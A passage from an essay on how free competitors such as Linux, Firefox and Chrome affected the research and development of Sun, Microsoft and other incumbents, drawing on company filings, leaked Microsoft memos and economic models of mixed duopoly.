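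Sun could afford this because it had a great deal of cash. A company with the same prospects but no cash would have had to cut research much sooner. Sun had operating losses of $5.5 billion from 2002 to 2005, including about $2.2 billion from writing down past acquisitions. Its cash and securities still never fell below $5.7 billion at the end of a fiscal year in that period. A legal settlement with Microsoft helped, adding $1.6 billion to Sun's income in 2004.

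Research spending jumped in 2006 partly because Sun bought StorageTek, a maker of data storage equipment, and the software company SeeBeyond that year, which added their research spending to its own. New accounting rules also made companies count employee stock options as an expense. By 2009 the enlarged company was spending less on research than the smaller Sun had in 2001. Sun Microsystems' *Form 10-Q* (2009), a quarterly report, shows a further cut of 16% in the quarter to September 2009, when revenue was down 25% on the year before.

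These totals don't show what Sun spent on Solaris, because the company reported one figure for processors, servers, storage and software together. The details it gave suggest that spending on new designs could fall while the total held steady. Research spending barely changed in fiscal 2003, but staff pay rose by $81 million and spending on prototypes dropped by $27 million. Prototype spending had already fallen by about $47 million the year before.

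### Linux, the crash and cheap processors

Many of Sun's best customers in 2000 were internet start-ups and telephone companies. Sun Microsystems (2000) reported revenue 60% higher in the quarter to October 2000 than a year earlier. When the dot-com boom ended, some of these customers went bankrupt and others stopped buying. Sun's sales of computer systems fell by 40%, from $12.4 billion in fiscal 2001 to $7.4 billion in 2002.

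Sun's storage sales fell by 35% in the same year, although Linux was not a direct substitute for a disk array. By 2005 computer sales were 53% below their 2001 level and storage sales were 50% below theirs. If Linux had caused most of the early drop, computer sales should have fallen much more than storage sales. The comparison is rough, because customers often bought Sun storage to go with Sun servers, so losing a server sale could mean losing a storage sale too. Even so, a fall this sudden and broad looks more like the effect of the crash than of a gradual switch to Linux.

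Sun blamed the recession for the fall in 2002. For 2003 it also blamed intense competition, especially for its cheaper computers. Its list of competitors that year included companies selling machines with Intel processors and Microsoft Windows, but did not mention Linux. By 2009 the list included Linux systems from Red Hat and others. A company has reasons to blame the economy rather than its products, so the omission in 2003 is weak evidence that Linux was unimportant.

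The crash does not explain the lack of a recovery as well as it explains the fall. Sun's revenue was still slowly falling in 2005, although customers were buying servers again. According to IDC, shipments of Linux servers in the third quarter of 2005 were 20.5% higher than a year before and shipments of Windows servers were 15.3% higher, but shipments of Unix servers were 13.7% lower. Gary Hein, an analyst at the Burton Group, told Network Computing that Linux and Windows were taking all the growth in the market. Revenue from Unix servers fell by only 0.4%, so they sold for about 15% more on average than a year earlier, as Unix makers lost sales of small machines but kept those of large, expensive ones.

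Linux and Windows both ran on cheap Intel-type processors, so it is hard to separate the effect of Linux on the makers of commercial Unix from the effect of the processors. When a customer replaced a Sun server with a Dell running Linux, some of the saving came from the hardware and some from the software. Without Linux, customers could still have bought the same Dell with Windows, which Microsoft was promoting hard against both Unix and Linux, or used BSD, another free form of Unix. But moving a Unix program to Windows usually meant more rewriting than moving it to Linux, and BSD had less support from large companies. Linux probably sped up the switch to Intel-type servers and took some sales that would otherwise have gone to Windows, but cheap processors would have hurt Sun even without Linux.

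The results of other server makers also suggest that the economy was not Sun's only problem. Rubens cites IDC figures from 2008, in which Sun's quarterly server revenue fell by 7.2% while IBM's rose by almost 14% and Dell's and HP's also grew. All three rivals sold Linux servers, but so did Sun by then, and IBM also sold mainframes. The figures therefore do not show that Sun lost ground because of its policy on Linux.

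### The fastest computers

Linux's advance is easiest to see in supercomputers. The Top500 project has listed the 500 fastest known computers twice a year since 1993, and Unix once ran 96% of them. In the November 2007 list, Linux ran 426 of the machines, Unix 30 and Windows six, according to Linux Magazine's *Top 500*. In a later list, Linux had 89.2% and commercial Unix 5%, according to Open Source Initiative's *Linux leads in Top500 supercomputers, again and even moreso*. By June 2013 Linux ran 476 (Hemsoth, 2013, *Linux Foundation Maps Top500 Run*). The last two Unix machines were still on the list around 2017, according to It's FOSS, a Linux website, and by November 2020 Linux ran all 500.

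Hemsoth notes that the measured speed of the listed supercomputers grew steadily as commercial Unix declined. Most of the extra speed came from faster processors and from joining more of them together, though the operating system had to keep up with such machines. Linux suited them because a laboratory could change the code for its own hardware and did not have to buy a licence for each of thousands of processors.

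The Top500 list of supercomputers is a poor guide to Linux use in ordinary businesses. Supercomputer centres employ expert programmers and write much of their own software, which makes switching easier for them than for a bank with an old payroll system. In 2004, when Linux was already spreading quickly through the list, customers still spent $2 billion on Unix software and only $198 million on Linux software. These figures understate the use of Linux, since many people paid nothing for it.

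### Was Sun racing?

Sun's research spending grew fastest during the boom, when orders were plentiful. In the quarter ending October 2000 it was 37% higher than a year earlier. After the crash it stayed roughly level, so the budget does not follow the pattern of a race against Linux. In 2003 Sun said it had to keep investing heavily to hold its position in a fast-moving market, but it planned only a slight increase. It expected better technology to earn higher profit margins, which is an ordinary commercial motive.

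Sun's processor development was closer to a race. In April 2004 Sun cancelled a planned processor, the UltraSPARC V, and turned to Niagara, a design that put several processing cores on a single chip. It launched Niagara in December 2005, six months early, to keep up with similar chips from IBM, Intel and AMD. The early launch is a sign of racing, but Sun's rivals here were companies selling processors, and Linux was at most an indirect cause.

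Most of Sun's spending looks like the defence of a product line that was losing customers, but some of it went to work at the frontier. DTrace and ZFS gave customers features that Linux lacked, which fits the idea of escaping competition. Sun did not escape for long, because customers who needed only an adequate system could get one almost free, and the better features persuaded too few of them to buy Sun's servers. Sun also cancelled its next processor in the quarter to June 2009, possibly because it had already agreed to the sale to Oracle.

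Operating systems kept improving after Sun's decline, but some of Sun's best work spread slowly. The licence Sun chose for OpenSolaris conflicts with the Linux licence, so Linux developers could not simply add ZFS or DTrace to the kernel. They spent years building their own equivalents, while the free BSD systems, whose licence allowed it, adopted both. In 2010 Oracle stopped publishing new Solaris code as it was written, and some of Sun's former engineers continued the open version under the name illumos. There is no good measure of how fast operating systems improved overall, so nobody can rule out that Sun would have produced more inventions like these with another decade of profits. Most of the routine work on Unix-like systems moved to Linux, where companies that competed to sell hardware and services shared the cost.

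## Linux and Windows on servers, 1998–2026

Dell, Compaq and other manufacturers built the machines that ran Windows NT, Microsoft's server operating system, so the cheap processors that drew customers away from the Unix makers brought customers to Microsoft. But in one respect Microsoft was more exposed to Linux than Sun was, because it charged for the operating system itself, while Sun earned most of its money from hardware.

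Microsoft also had defences that Sun lacked. Most office computers already ran Windows, so Microsoft could design its server software to work best with them. It could also bundle new functions into Windows, which left other companies little room to sell them separately.

Switching costs protected Microsoft too. Economides and Katsamakas (2006) point out in *Linux vs. Windows* that a company could move to Linux more cheaply from Unix than from Windows. Linux may still have hurt Microsoft even as Windows server sales rose, because it was winning Unix customers who might otherwise have chosen Windows.

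### The Halloween memoranda

In August 1998 Vinod Valloppillil, a Microsoft engineer, wrote a confidential memo on open-source software. He wrote a second, on Linux, with his colleague Josh Cohen. Someone leaked the first to Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, who published it with his own comments over the Halloween weekend and the second soon after. Salon (1998) reported that Microsoft had confirmed the first memo was genuine, but according to Raymond the company called it an engineering study that did not define policy. The memos are good evidence of what some Microsoft engineers feared but weaker evidence of what the company's managers decided.

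In *Linux OS Competitive Analysis*, Valloppillil and Cohen (1998) expected Linux to take revenue from NT Server soon, starting with simple jobs such as file and printer sharing. They thought Windows on the desktop would be safe for some time, because Linux was hard for ordinary users to set up and customers had too many Windows programs to switch. They also saw that Compaq and Dell might get a lower price for Windows just by credibly threatening to install Linux.

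Cobalt, a small manufacturer that Sun later bought, aimed to sell a complete Linux server for about $1,000. NT Server alone cost $800 at retail, according to *Halloween Document I* (Valloppillil, 1998).

Valloppillil and Cohen's answer was partly to build a better product. They called innovation in the core of Windows "an ongoing requirement", which fits the idea that firms innovate to escape competition. They were less sure that Microsoft could keep the benefit, because Linux programmers might wait for it to pay for new features in NT and then copy the best ones. Linux programmers had already reproduced one NT function for sending files over a network, and Valloppillil estimated that this took about two weeks from idea to finished code. If most features were that easy to copy, research on them would earn Microsoft very little.

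He therefore also proposed making Windows harder to copy. Free programs had done well on servers because computers exchanged web pages and email under simple, public rules, called protocols. Microsoft could "de-commoditize" these protocols by extending them or creating new ones, to keep open-source projects out of the market. Some of that work would give customers useful functions, but Raymond objected that it would also lock them in, since only Microsoft's programs would fully support the new protocols. Research spending on such a project would look the same in the accounts as spending on a faster or more reliable system.

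The plan had little success on the public web. By January 2005 Apache, a free program for running websites, had more than 68% of the market and Microsoft's equivalent had about 20%, according to figures that Economides and Katsamakas cite. Microsoft had more control inside companies, where servers had to work with Windows desktops. The European Union later ordered it to publish some of the protocols that connected servers and desktops.

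Valloppillil also thought Linux would slow down once it had caught up with Unix. He compared its developers to a driver following another car's tail lights, who needs no map until he overtakes it. Raymond replied that open-source projects make it easier to try new ideas, and that innovation takes only one person with a good idea.

### Get the Facts

Valloppillil had warned that spreading doubt about open-source software would not work, because customers could see that its code would outlive any one supplier. Microsoft nevertheless ran its "Get the Facts" campaign in the mid-2000s, using reports by outside researchers to argue that Linux could cost more than Windows once a company had paid for staff, training and support. In 2003 Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, also described Linux as a clone of a system more than 20 years old and asked who would take over if a leading developer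 left.

The argument about cost was plausible for companies that already ran Windows, because switching would require them to retrain staff and replace programs. Economides and Katsamakas accepted that the total cost of Linux might be higher at the time. They also cited a study that found 0.17 security flaws per 1,000 lines of code in the Linux kernel, compared with an average of 10 to 20 in commercial software. That average wasn't specific to Windows, so it doesn't show how Windows compared with Linux.

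### When a priced system survives a free one

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006), in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, built a mathematical model of the contest. In each period a new group of customers chooses between Windows, at a price, and Linux, which is free. Each system gets better as more people use it, because users report faults and other companies write programs for it. The effect of past use fades at a rate $\delta$. Use of Linux counts for more than use of Windows, by a factor $\sigma$ greater than 1, because Linux users can repair the code themselves. The lead of Windows is then

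$$y = y_W - \sigma y_L$$

where $y_W$ and $y_L$ are the accumulated users of Windows and Linux, after fading. At some level of the lead, $y_0$, customers find the two systems equally good. Microsoft can charge for Windows only while its lead is above that level, and the model assumes that it starts there.

The largest lead Microsoft could sustain is the one it would have if every new customer took Windows. Each period would add one group of users while a share $\delta$ of the total faded, so the lead would settle at $1/\delta$. Windows can survive if

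$$y_0 < \frac{1}{\delta}$$

and Linux drives it out if $y_0$ is greater than $1/\delta$. Suppose the systems are equally good when the lead is 6. If past use fades by 10% a year, Microsoft can sustain a lead of up to 10, so Windows survives. If it fades by 20%, the most Microsoft can sustain is 5, and Windows eventually loses even at a price of zero.

This condition does not depend on $\sigma$, the speed at which Linux improves with use, so Windows can survive however fast that is. Microsoft can set its price low enough to win almost every new customer, which leaves Linux with too few users to improve quickly. This requires Microsoft to give up some profit now to protect later sales. In the model, if Microsoft charged the price that earned the most today, half the new customers would choose Linux, and Linux would overtake Windows.

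Survival may not pay for much research, though. Take the case where past use fades by 10% a year, and suppose Microsoft holds its lead at 8. Suppose also that the keenest customer would pay up to $1,000 for Windows when Linux is free. The model's equations then give these results:

| Windows users needed to match one Linux user | Share of new customers Microsoft must win | Price it can charge |
|---|---|---|
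| 3 | 95% | $50 |
| 9 | 98% | $20 |

The basic model has no development costs, so Microsoft can stay in the market at any price above zero. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat acknowledge that a fixed cost in each period would make Microsoft more likely to be forced out.

Customers who refuse to buy Windows at any price can also change the result. If 5% of customers commit to Linux, Microsoft can never win more than 95%. In the same example, if one Linux user counts for three Windows users, Windows's largest lead is 8 and it survives. If one counts for nine, the largest lead is 5 and Linux drives Windows out. A government that tells its offices to use Linux could therefore affect the outcome more than its own purchases suggest.

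The economists looked for this effect in 22 countries. Linux had a larger share of server shipments, relative to Windows, in countries where public bodies promoted open-source software. The link is statistically significant, but the sample is small and all ten countries with such bodies were in western Europe. Governments may also have promoted Linux because local programmers already liked it.

Pirated copies of Windows had the opposite effect in the model, because Microsoft lost some sales to them but gained users. Across 45 countries, Linux did worse where piracy was more common, though that result is significant only at the 10% level.

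In an extension of the model, customers also care about which system will be better in later years. Microsoft can then sell more by changing their expectations without improving Windows, which gives it a reason to run a campaign like "Get the Facts".

The model does not show whether a free rival raises or lowers research spending, because Microsoft does not choose a research budget in it and quality follows from use. Models that include this choice give different results. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat describe one by Jürgen Bitzer in which a free system very similar to a commercial one pushes prices too low to cover development, so the seller gives up. In a later model by Bitzer and Philipp Schröder, which Economides and Katsamakas describe, competition between open-source and commercial software makes both sides invest more.

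### Which system attracts more investment

Economides and Katsamakas compared two separate markets, one with a commercial operating system and one with a free system, and worked out who would invest in each system and in the applications that run on it. The two systems do not compete in this model, so it cannot show how Microsoft would respond to Linux.

Application companies invest more when the operating system is free, because customers who pay nothing for the system will pay more for the application, and the companies owe no access fee to a platform owner. If adopting the free system costs nothing, the equations imply that a company earns between 25% and 44% as much from improving an application on the commercial system as on the free one.

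Much of that gap comes from the access fee, which accounts for all of it in the extreme case where the price of the operating system has no effect on demand for the application. Microsoft's actual terms were gentler. Economides and Katsamakas (2006), in *Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source*, note that Microsoft gave application developers information and resources, and earned money from them by licensing development tools. So Linux's real advantage for application companies was probably smaller than in the model.

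Either a company or the developers of a free system could invest more in the operating system itself. A company invests to raise its profit, while the developers of a free system invest because they use it and because a successful project helps their careers. Without the career benefit, and leaving aside the effect of applications, the developers would invest more than the company only if they made up more than half of all users. Few operating systems have that many developers among their users. A strong enough career benefit can lead developers to invest more even when they are a minority, but a high cost of adopting the free system weakens this effect.

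The model also assumes that a dollar or an hour of work achieves the same on both systems, which supporters of each side disputed. The equation for investment in the free system covers only developers who use that system themselves. It leaves out companies such as IBM that paid programmers to improve Linux, so the model probably understates how much investment a free system can attract.

### From Windows Server to Azure

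Microsoft kept developing its server system after 1998. Windows 2000 added a central directory of a company's users and computers, and later versions added tools for running several virtual computers on one machine. Some of this matched the memos' advice to integrate servers with desktops, but Valloppillil listed several of the projects as already under way, so Linux cannot have been the only reason for them. The release dates do not suggest a race either. Linux was spreading quickly, yet customers waited five years between Windows Server 2003 and Windows Server 2008, with only an interim release in 2005.

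Amazon began renting out computing power by the hour in 2006. Customers of such a cloud service don't need to buy a server or, in many cases, choose an operating system supplier. Microsoft announced its own service, Windows Azure, in 2008 and opened it to paying customers in 2010. It was built around Windows at first, but in 2012 Microsoft let customers run Linux on it.

Linux had become a complement to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which earned money from customers' computing time whichever operating system they ran. Refusing Linux would have sent many of those customers to Amazon. Under Satya Nadella, chief executive from 2014, Microsoft dropped "Windows" from the service's name, and in 2016 it joined the Linux Foundation, which supports Linux development. The next year it released a Linux version of SQL Server, its database program, which had previously required Windows. That removed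 a reason to buy Windows Server, but let Microsoft sell the database to companies that had chosen Linux.

In 2019 Sasha Levin, a Microsoft engineer, wrote that Azure's customers used Linux more than Windows. Microsoft has since said that Linux runs on more than 60% of the processor cores its customers rent. But Linux has not driven out Windows Server. Microsoft still sells it and released the 2025 version in November 2024.

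Nobody has a reliable count of all servers, because free copies of Linux leave no record of a sale. In 1998 Valloppillil and Cohen found estimates of Linux's users ranging from 5 million to 10 million, while IDC's figures implied only about 750,000 Linux servers. Linux now leads on servers, but its share depends on whether one counts machines, websites or sales. It has displaced Windows very little on desktops.

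### Did Linux change Microsoft's research?

Microsoft's annual reports show research spending growing almost elevenfold between 1999 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Its fiscal year ends in June.

| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ billion) | R&D spending ($ billion) | R&D intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 19.7 | 3.0 | 15.0% |
| 2005 | 39.8 | 6.2 | 15.5% |
| 2010 | 62.5 | 8.7 | 13.9% |
| 2015 | 93.6 | 12.0 | 12.9% |
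| 2020 | 143.0 | 19.3 | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 281.7 | 32.5 | 11.5% |

These totals combine server software with work on Office, the Xbox games console, search and artificial intelligence, as well as the research of companies that Microsoft bought. They show that Microsoft's research as a whole did not collapse after Linux arrived. But they are not good evidence that Linux raised the total, because sales grew even faster than research, and a company with fourteen times the revenue would probably have spent much more even without a free rival.

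The case that Linux redirected research is stronger, though Amazon was probably the more immediate cause. Microsoft's engineers identified Linux as a threat in 1998, but the company did not announce Azure until 2008, two years after Amazon began renting out computers. The two causes are hard to separate because Amazon relied heavily on Linux, which let it add machines without paying Microsoft or a Unix maker for each one. This made it cheaper for Amazon to enter the market, and Amazon's success gave Microsoft a reason to build its own cloud service. Microsoft could afford to do so because desktop Windows and Office were still earning large profits, while Sun had no comparable business to fund such a move.

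## Internet Explorer's halt and Firefox, 1995–2008

Microsoft charged for its server software, which competed with the free Linux, but it gave Internet Explorer away. It did this first as a newcomer competing with Netscape, which charged for its browser, and later as the incumbent, when the free Firefox browser appeared. Firefox could therefore take users from Microsoft but no licence income.

### How Netscape lost its licence income

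Netscape posted the first test version of its Navigator browser in October 1994. Slivka (2021), the first head of Microsoft's browser project, says he recruited a team of six that month to build a competitor.

Microsoft's managers cared more about protecting Windows than about selling a browser. Navigator ran on several operating systems, and programmers might start writing applications for it instead of for Windows. Customers would then lose little by buying a computer without Windows. In early 1995 Microsoft's browser staff considered charging for Internet Explorer as part of an add-on to Windows 95. Senior executives decided to include it at no extra cost because they wanted as many people as possible to use it. In 1997 some employees proposed charging for parts of version 4, and the executives refused for the same reason.

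Being free was not enough for Internet Explorer to beat Netscape. Slivka recalls that it at first gained only a few percentage points of the market, although it came with every new Windows 95 computer. Version 3, released in August 1996, impressed reviewers, and within a year Internet Explorer's share passed 30%. Microsoft also paid the internet provider AOL for each subscriber who switched to Internet Explorer, and threatened to cancel Office for Apple's computers unless Apple promoted the browser. Netscape Navigator's share of use fell from over 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997.

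Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year developing Internet Explorer from 1995. Slivka's team, which had 67 people by August 1996, released three versions in 22 months. Many of its members worked 80 to 100 hours a week for 17 of those months, which looks much more like a race than anything Sun did against Linux. By 1999 Microsoft had more than 1,000 people working on the browser. Sink, a developer at Spyglass, whose code Microsoft had licensed to build Internet Explorer, heard a similar number while Microsoft was working on version 4. He recalls in *Browser Wars* that this was 50 times the size of Spyglass's browser team and almost as many people as Netscape employed in total. Spyglass soon turned to software for devices other than personal computers.

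Total investment in browsers therefore almost certainly rose during the contest, even as the free product drove out companies that charged for theirs. Microsoft would probably have spent some of the money even without competition from Netscape, because customers wanted to use the web and IBM had already announced free browsing software for its own operating system.

Browser licences brought in about 45% of Netscape's revenue in the last quarter of 1996 and about 13% a year later. Total revenue came nowhere near tripling over that year, so browser income also fell in absolute terms. On 22 January 1998 Netscape made its browser free and promised to publish the source code of the next version, so that anyone could modify it. Mitchell Baker, who later led the resulting Mozilla project, reprinted the announcement in *Anyone remember this?* (2008).

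Netscape hoped thousands of outside programmers would improve the browser. It also expected a free browser to bring customers to its business software and website, which by then earned most of its money. Judging by its revenue figures, Netscape had little income left to lose by giving the browser away.

Netscape published the first code on 31 March 1998 through a new website, mozilla.org (Netscape, 1998), and AOL agreed to buy the company later that year. The programmers then spent years rewriting the browser from scratch, and Microsoft had no serious rival during that time.

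### Five years without a new version

Microsoft released version 6 of Internet Explorer in August 2001, six years after version 1. Version 7 came five years later, in October 2006. The browser's share of use was about 96% in 2002, according to *Dean Hachamovitch*, Lindberg's interview with the manager who later ran the team. Spolsky wrote in *Internet Explorer 7.0* (Joel on Software, 2003) that Microsoft had done "virtually no work" on the browser for a couple of years and seemed unwilling to spend money on a battle it thought it had won.

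After August 2004, while version 7 was in development, Hachamovitch wrote a Microsoft blog post, *What have you guys been doing since IE6?*, explaining where the engineers had gone. Many of those who had built the browser's underlying technology moved to parts of the next Windows, such as its new graphics system, Avalon. Others went to the Windows desktop, the MSN internet service or instant messaging, and a few to Office or the Xbox. The remaining staff mainly fixed security flaws and made hundreds of special changes for large customers. Hachamovitch conceded that all this was not enough.

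An unnamed Microsoft executive told the writer Charles Ferguson that the company had "effectively disbanded the Internet Explorer group after killing Netscape", in a passage that Willison (2004) quoted on his weblog that December. Lindberg also writes that Microsoft disbanded the team soon after version 6, but Hachamovitch told him that its main focus had been servicing the existing product.

At a conference in March 2006, Hachamovitch told web developers, "We messed up." Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft releases Beta 2 of IE7, as Gates apologizes for long wait* (2006) adds that he then qualified the apology by saying Microsoft was committed to the browser but had not shown it well. Bill Gates said more directly at the same event that the company had waited too long to release a new version.

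The accounts agree that many of the engineers who could have built a new version left, while others kept the old one running. They differ on whether a browser team still existed and whether Microsoft had lost interest or only seemed to. Either way, Microsoft nearly stopped investing in new versions of Internet Explorer. The size of the cut is unknown, because Microsoft did not publish a browser budget and the figure of $100 million a year covers only the 1990s.

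Microsoft moved its browser engineers to other products but didn't cut research overall, since its total research spending roughly doubled between fiscal years 1999 and 2005. This fits Arrow's argument about secure monopolists. Microsoft had even less reason to innovate than Intel would have without AMD, because it earned nothing directly when users upgraded their browsers.

Slivka blames a change of strategy. He says that Steve Ballmer, as chief executive, chose to defend Windows and Office from the internet and gave up Microsoft's lead in browsers. A better browser would have made it easier for websites to replace Windows programs. Slivka had left Microsoft by 2000 and did not take part in the later decisions, but his explanation matches the company's original reason for building a browser. It is also compatible with Arrow's explanation, because Microsoft could safely neglect its browser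 only while users had no better browser to switch to.

Microsoft also tied the browser to Windows. In a Microsoft online chat in May 2003, a program manager said there would be "no future standalone installations", so new versions would come only as part of the operating system. A spokesperson later said the company had not decided yet, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's browser play*. But in July 2004 the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2004) reported that Microsoft still had no plans for a new version before the next Windows, code-named Longhorn, which it expected in 2006.

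### Firefox and the money from search

The rewrite of Netscape's browser produced a strong competitor to Internet Explorer in 2003. Spolsky had tried almost every Mozilla release for three years, and that June he made an early version of Firefox, then called Firebird, his main browser. It blocked unwanted pop-up windows, could open several pages as tabs in one window, and searched within a page as the user typed. He thought it might give Microsoft a reason to improve Internet Explorer again, though probably not for a long time. AOL, which owned Netscape, showed less interest. That year it settled a lawsuit with Microsoft for $750 million and secured the right to keep using Internet Explorer.

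The non-profit Mozilla Foundation, which began work in July 2003, released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. Internet Explorer's share had fallen from 96% to 85% by about the time its version 7 came out, a loss of about 11 percentage points to all its rivals combined. Baker reported in *beyond sustainability* (2007) that about 120 million people used Firefox in October 2007.

Most of the money for Firefox came from Google. The browser opened on a Google search page and had a Google search box in its toolbar, according to IT Pro's *Mozilla heavily reliant on Google revenue*. The free browser complemented Google's search business, which earned money from advertisements beside the results and paid Mozilla royalties for searches by Firefox users.

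Mozilla's revenue was $5.8 million in 2004, according to Softpedia's *53 Million Revenue For Mozilla*. It rose to $52.9 million in 2005, including $50.5 million in search royalties. The Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2006) shows that about 95% of 2005 revenue came from a single contract. Revenue reached $79 million in 2008, the year Google launched its own browser, Chrome.

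The royalties helped Firefox grow, but they arrived too late to explain how it began. Even in 2005 Mozilla spent only $8.2 million, including $6.1 million on software development, about 6% of what Microsoft had spent each year on developing Internet Explorer in the late 1990s. This comparison understates the resources that went into Firefox, because it leaves out what Netscape and AOL had already spent on the code and the unpaid work of volunteers. More than 1,000 people contributed code to Firefox 2, and Mozilla employed only about 50 of them.

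### Why Microsoft returned to the browser

Gates announced Internet Explorer 7 on 15 February 2005, for Windows XP as well as the next version of Windows. eWeek called this a complete about-face, meant to keep customers who might leave because of security problems or missing features.

The decision probably dates from the second half of 2004. In July, Microsoft had no plan to release a new version soon, but by mid-December the unnamed executive was saying that the company had recently rebuilt its browser team. Hachamovitch joined the team at about that time, according to *Microsoft's IE Chief Takes New Role, Windows Phone's Belfiore Picks Up Slack* (Schwartz, 2013). Firefox 1.0 and Service Pack 2, a large security update for Windows XP, both came out in those months, so the dates alone do not show what changed Microsoft's mind.

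Microsoft's stated reason was security. In *IE7*, a Microsoft post from the day of the announcement, Hachamovitch wrote that customers welcomed the Windows XP update but wanted more protection, and sooner. He did not mention Firefox, but several readers credited it in the comments. Companies have a reason not to advertise rivals, so the omission is only weak evidence that Firefox didn't matter.

Security is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When customers first complained about security in 2003, Microsoft responded with the Windows XP update but no new version of the browser. Besides security improvements, version 7 added tabs, which Firefox had made popular, and more than 200 changes to how the browser handled CSS, the language that controls the layout of web pages. Hachamovitch told Lindberg that he had looked at other browsers while developing it.

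Internet Explorer's security flaws also gave people a reason to switch to Firefox. By July 2004 some security experts were already suggesting that customers consider browsers from other companies. If no good alternative had existed, the same flaws would have annoyed customers, but Microsoft would have lost far fewer users.

Delays to Windows help explain why the gap lasted so long. The Windows group became seriously bogged down in Longhorn, according to MIT Technology Review's *What Sinofsky's Departure Suggests About the Current State and Likely Future*, and a browser tied to Longhorn had to wait for it. Microsoft released Longhorn to consumers as Windows Vista in January 2007, only three months after it released Internet Explorer 7 for Windows XP, so the change of plan brought the new browser forward by very little. The change mattered more to people who kept Windows XP, who would otherwise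 have had no new version.

Web search gave Microsoft another reason to return. The unnamed executive said that his company had noticed both Firefox's growing share and the value of a better browser in the search market. Mozilla's later accounts give a rough idea of that value. Its 2007 revenue was $75 million, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla 2007 Financial FAQ*, or about 60 cents for each of its 120 million users. At that rate, 500 million users would bring in $300 million a year, three times what Microsoft had spent each year developing Internet Explorer. The real figure would have been lower, because Google paid less per search as volume grew and Microsoft's own search engine was less popular.

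Firefox gave Microsoft a reason to resume work on Internet Explorer, because everyone who switched to Firefox got Google as the default search engine. Search alone does not explain the timing, since Internet Explorer had almost the whole market in 2002 and Microsoft still was not improving it.

Firefox is therefore the best-supported explanation for Microsoft's return to browser development, with security a large part of why users left Internet Explorer. The evidence is circumstantial apart from one unnamed executive's remark. Microsoft nearly stopped investing in its browser after it beat Netscape, and started again when Firefox began to take its users, although neither Microsoft nor Mozilla earned anything from selling browsers. A free rival can thus push an incumbent to invest even when the incumbent has no sales revenue to protect, provided it has something else to lose. Microsoft stood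 to lose search traffic and some of its influence over how programmers wrote for the web.

Microsoft developed Internet Explorer more slowly after resuming work on it than it had while competing with Netscape. Version 7 came out six days before Firefox 2, but 20 months after Microsoft announced it and after a series of public test versions. Gates promised updates as often as every nine to 12 months, according to InformationWeek's *Gates Vows A New Internet Explorer Every Year* (2006). Version 8 came out in March 2009, 29 months after version 7.

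## Chrome and the shared Chromium engine, 2008–2026

Google released its browser, Chrome, in September 2008, when Internet Explorer had about three-quarters of the market, according to Datamation's *Here Comes Google's Browser*. Chrome was free, but so were Internet Explorer, Firefox and Apple's Safari, so Google wasn't undercutting anyone on price. Google published the code beneath Chrome as Chromium, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even in a product whose other code stays private. Other browser makers could therefore build their own browsers from their new competitor's code.

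The hardest part of a browser to build is its engine, which turns a web page's code into the text, pictures and buttons on the screen. A second engine runs JavaScript, the programming language that makes pages interactive. For Chrome, Google took the first engine from WebKit, an open-source project that Apple led, and wrote the second, V8, itself.

### What was new in Chrome

Most browsers in 2008 ran all open pages in a single process (a program that the operating system manages as one unit), so one faulty page could crash the rest. Chrome spread pages over separate processes and kept each in a "sandbox", which limited the damage a malicious page could do to the computer. This design used more memory, though Chromium Blog's *Google Chrome Memory Usage* (2008) pointed out that people who added up the memory used by each process in Windows XP were counting shared memory twice.

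Sundar Pichai, who helped lead the Chrome project and is now Google's chief executive, later told a court that this security design was the first of its kind in a browser. Microsoft had independently arrived at part of the idea. A reader's comment on Resig's (2008) post *About the just-leaked Google Chrome browser* quotes a member of the Internet Explorer team saying that version 8, then in testing, also gave each tab its own process.

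V8 made JavaScript faster by translating it into machine code, the processor's own instructions, before running it. Most older engines worked through a program step by step and repeated much of the same work each time. V8 also tracked how a program arranged its data, so it could often find a value without searching for it by name.

Chrome installed its updates in the background, and from 2010 Google released a new version about every six weeks. Users of Internet Explorer 6 had waited five years for Internet Explorer 7.

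### Why a search company paid for it

The Chromium Blog post *Welcome to Chromium* (2008) said that Google published the code mainly to help drive the web forward, and acknowledged that Google would benefit too. A faster browser lets people do more on the web, so they search more and see more advertisements. Google had similar reasons for giving away Android.

Google also needed a reliable way to reach its users. It began developing Chrome in 2006, according to a court brief by Google (2025). That same year, Microsoft added a search box to Internet Explorer and could influence which search engine the box used. With its own browser, Google could set the default itself. That default now accounts for 20% of all US searches, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the government's search monopoly case against Google.

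### Faster browsers and shorter waits

Browser makers began competing on JavaScript speed shortly before Chrome appeared. In 2007, Apple's WebKit team published SunSpider, a speed test that times a set of short programs. Apple announced a faster JavaScript engine in June 2008, and Mozilla announced one that August. Mozilla advertised Firefox 3.5, released in June 2009, as more than twice as fast as Firefox 3.

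In reviewers' tests, Internet Explorer 8 took several times as long as Chrome to finish the SunSpider test. Microsoft wrote a new JavaScript engine, Chakra, for version 9 in 2011 and closed the gap on that test. Such results exaggerate what users gained, because companies tuned their engines to the tests. Google retired its own later test, Octane, in 2017 for this reason.

New versions also came out more often. Internet Explorer 8 came out 29 months after version 7, version 9 took another 24 months, version 10 took 19 and version 11 took 12. Mozilla, which had released major versions of Firefox up to 20 months apart, switched to a six-week cycle in 2011. Apple kept releasing a new Safari about once a year. A six-week release contains much less than an annual one, so these dates are a better measure of how quickly improvements reached users than of how much work went into them.

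Microsoft and Apple did not publish their browser budgets. Mozilla's revenue rose from $79 million in 2008 to $311 million in 2012. Most of it came from Google's search payments, so Google was paying for much of a competitor's response to Chrome.

Chrome was not the only cause of the speed-up. Apple and Mozilla had started early, Firefox had already brought Microsoft back to browser development, and popular web programs such as Gmail gave all browser makers a reason to run JavaScript faster. But Chrome quickly took users from Internet Explorer, and by 2014 it was the most widely used browser in the United States. As Microsoft lost users, the time between its browser releases kept shrinking, and it wrote Chakra after Chrome had shown how far behind it was. Chrome probably made the existing competition considerably more intense, especially for Microsoft.

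### Opera and Microsoft give up their engines

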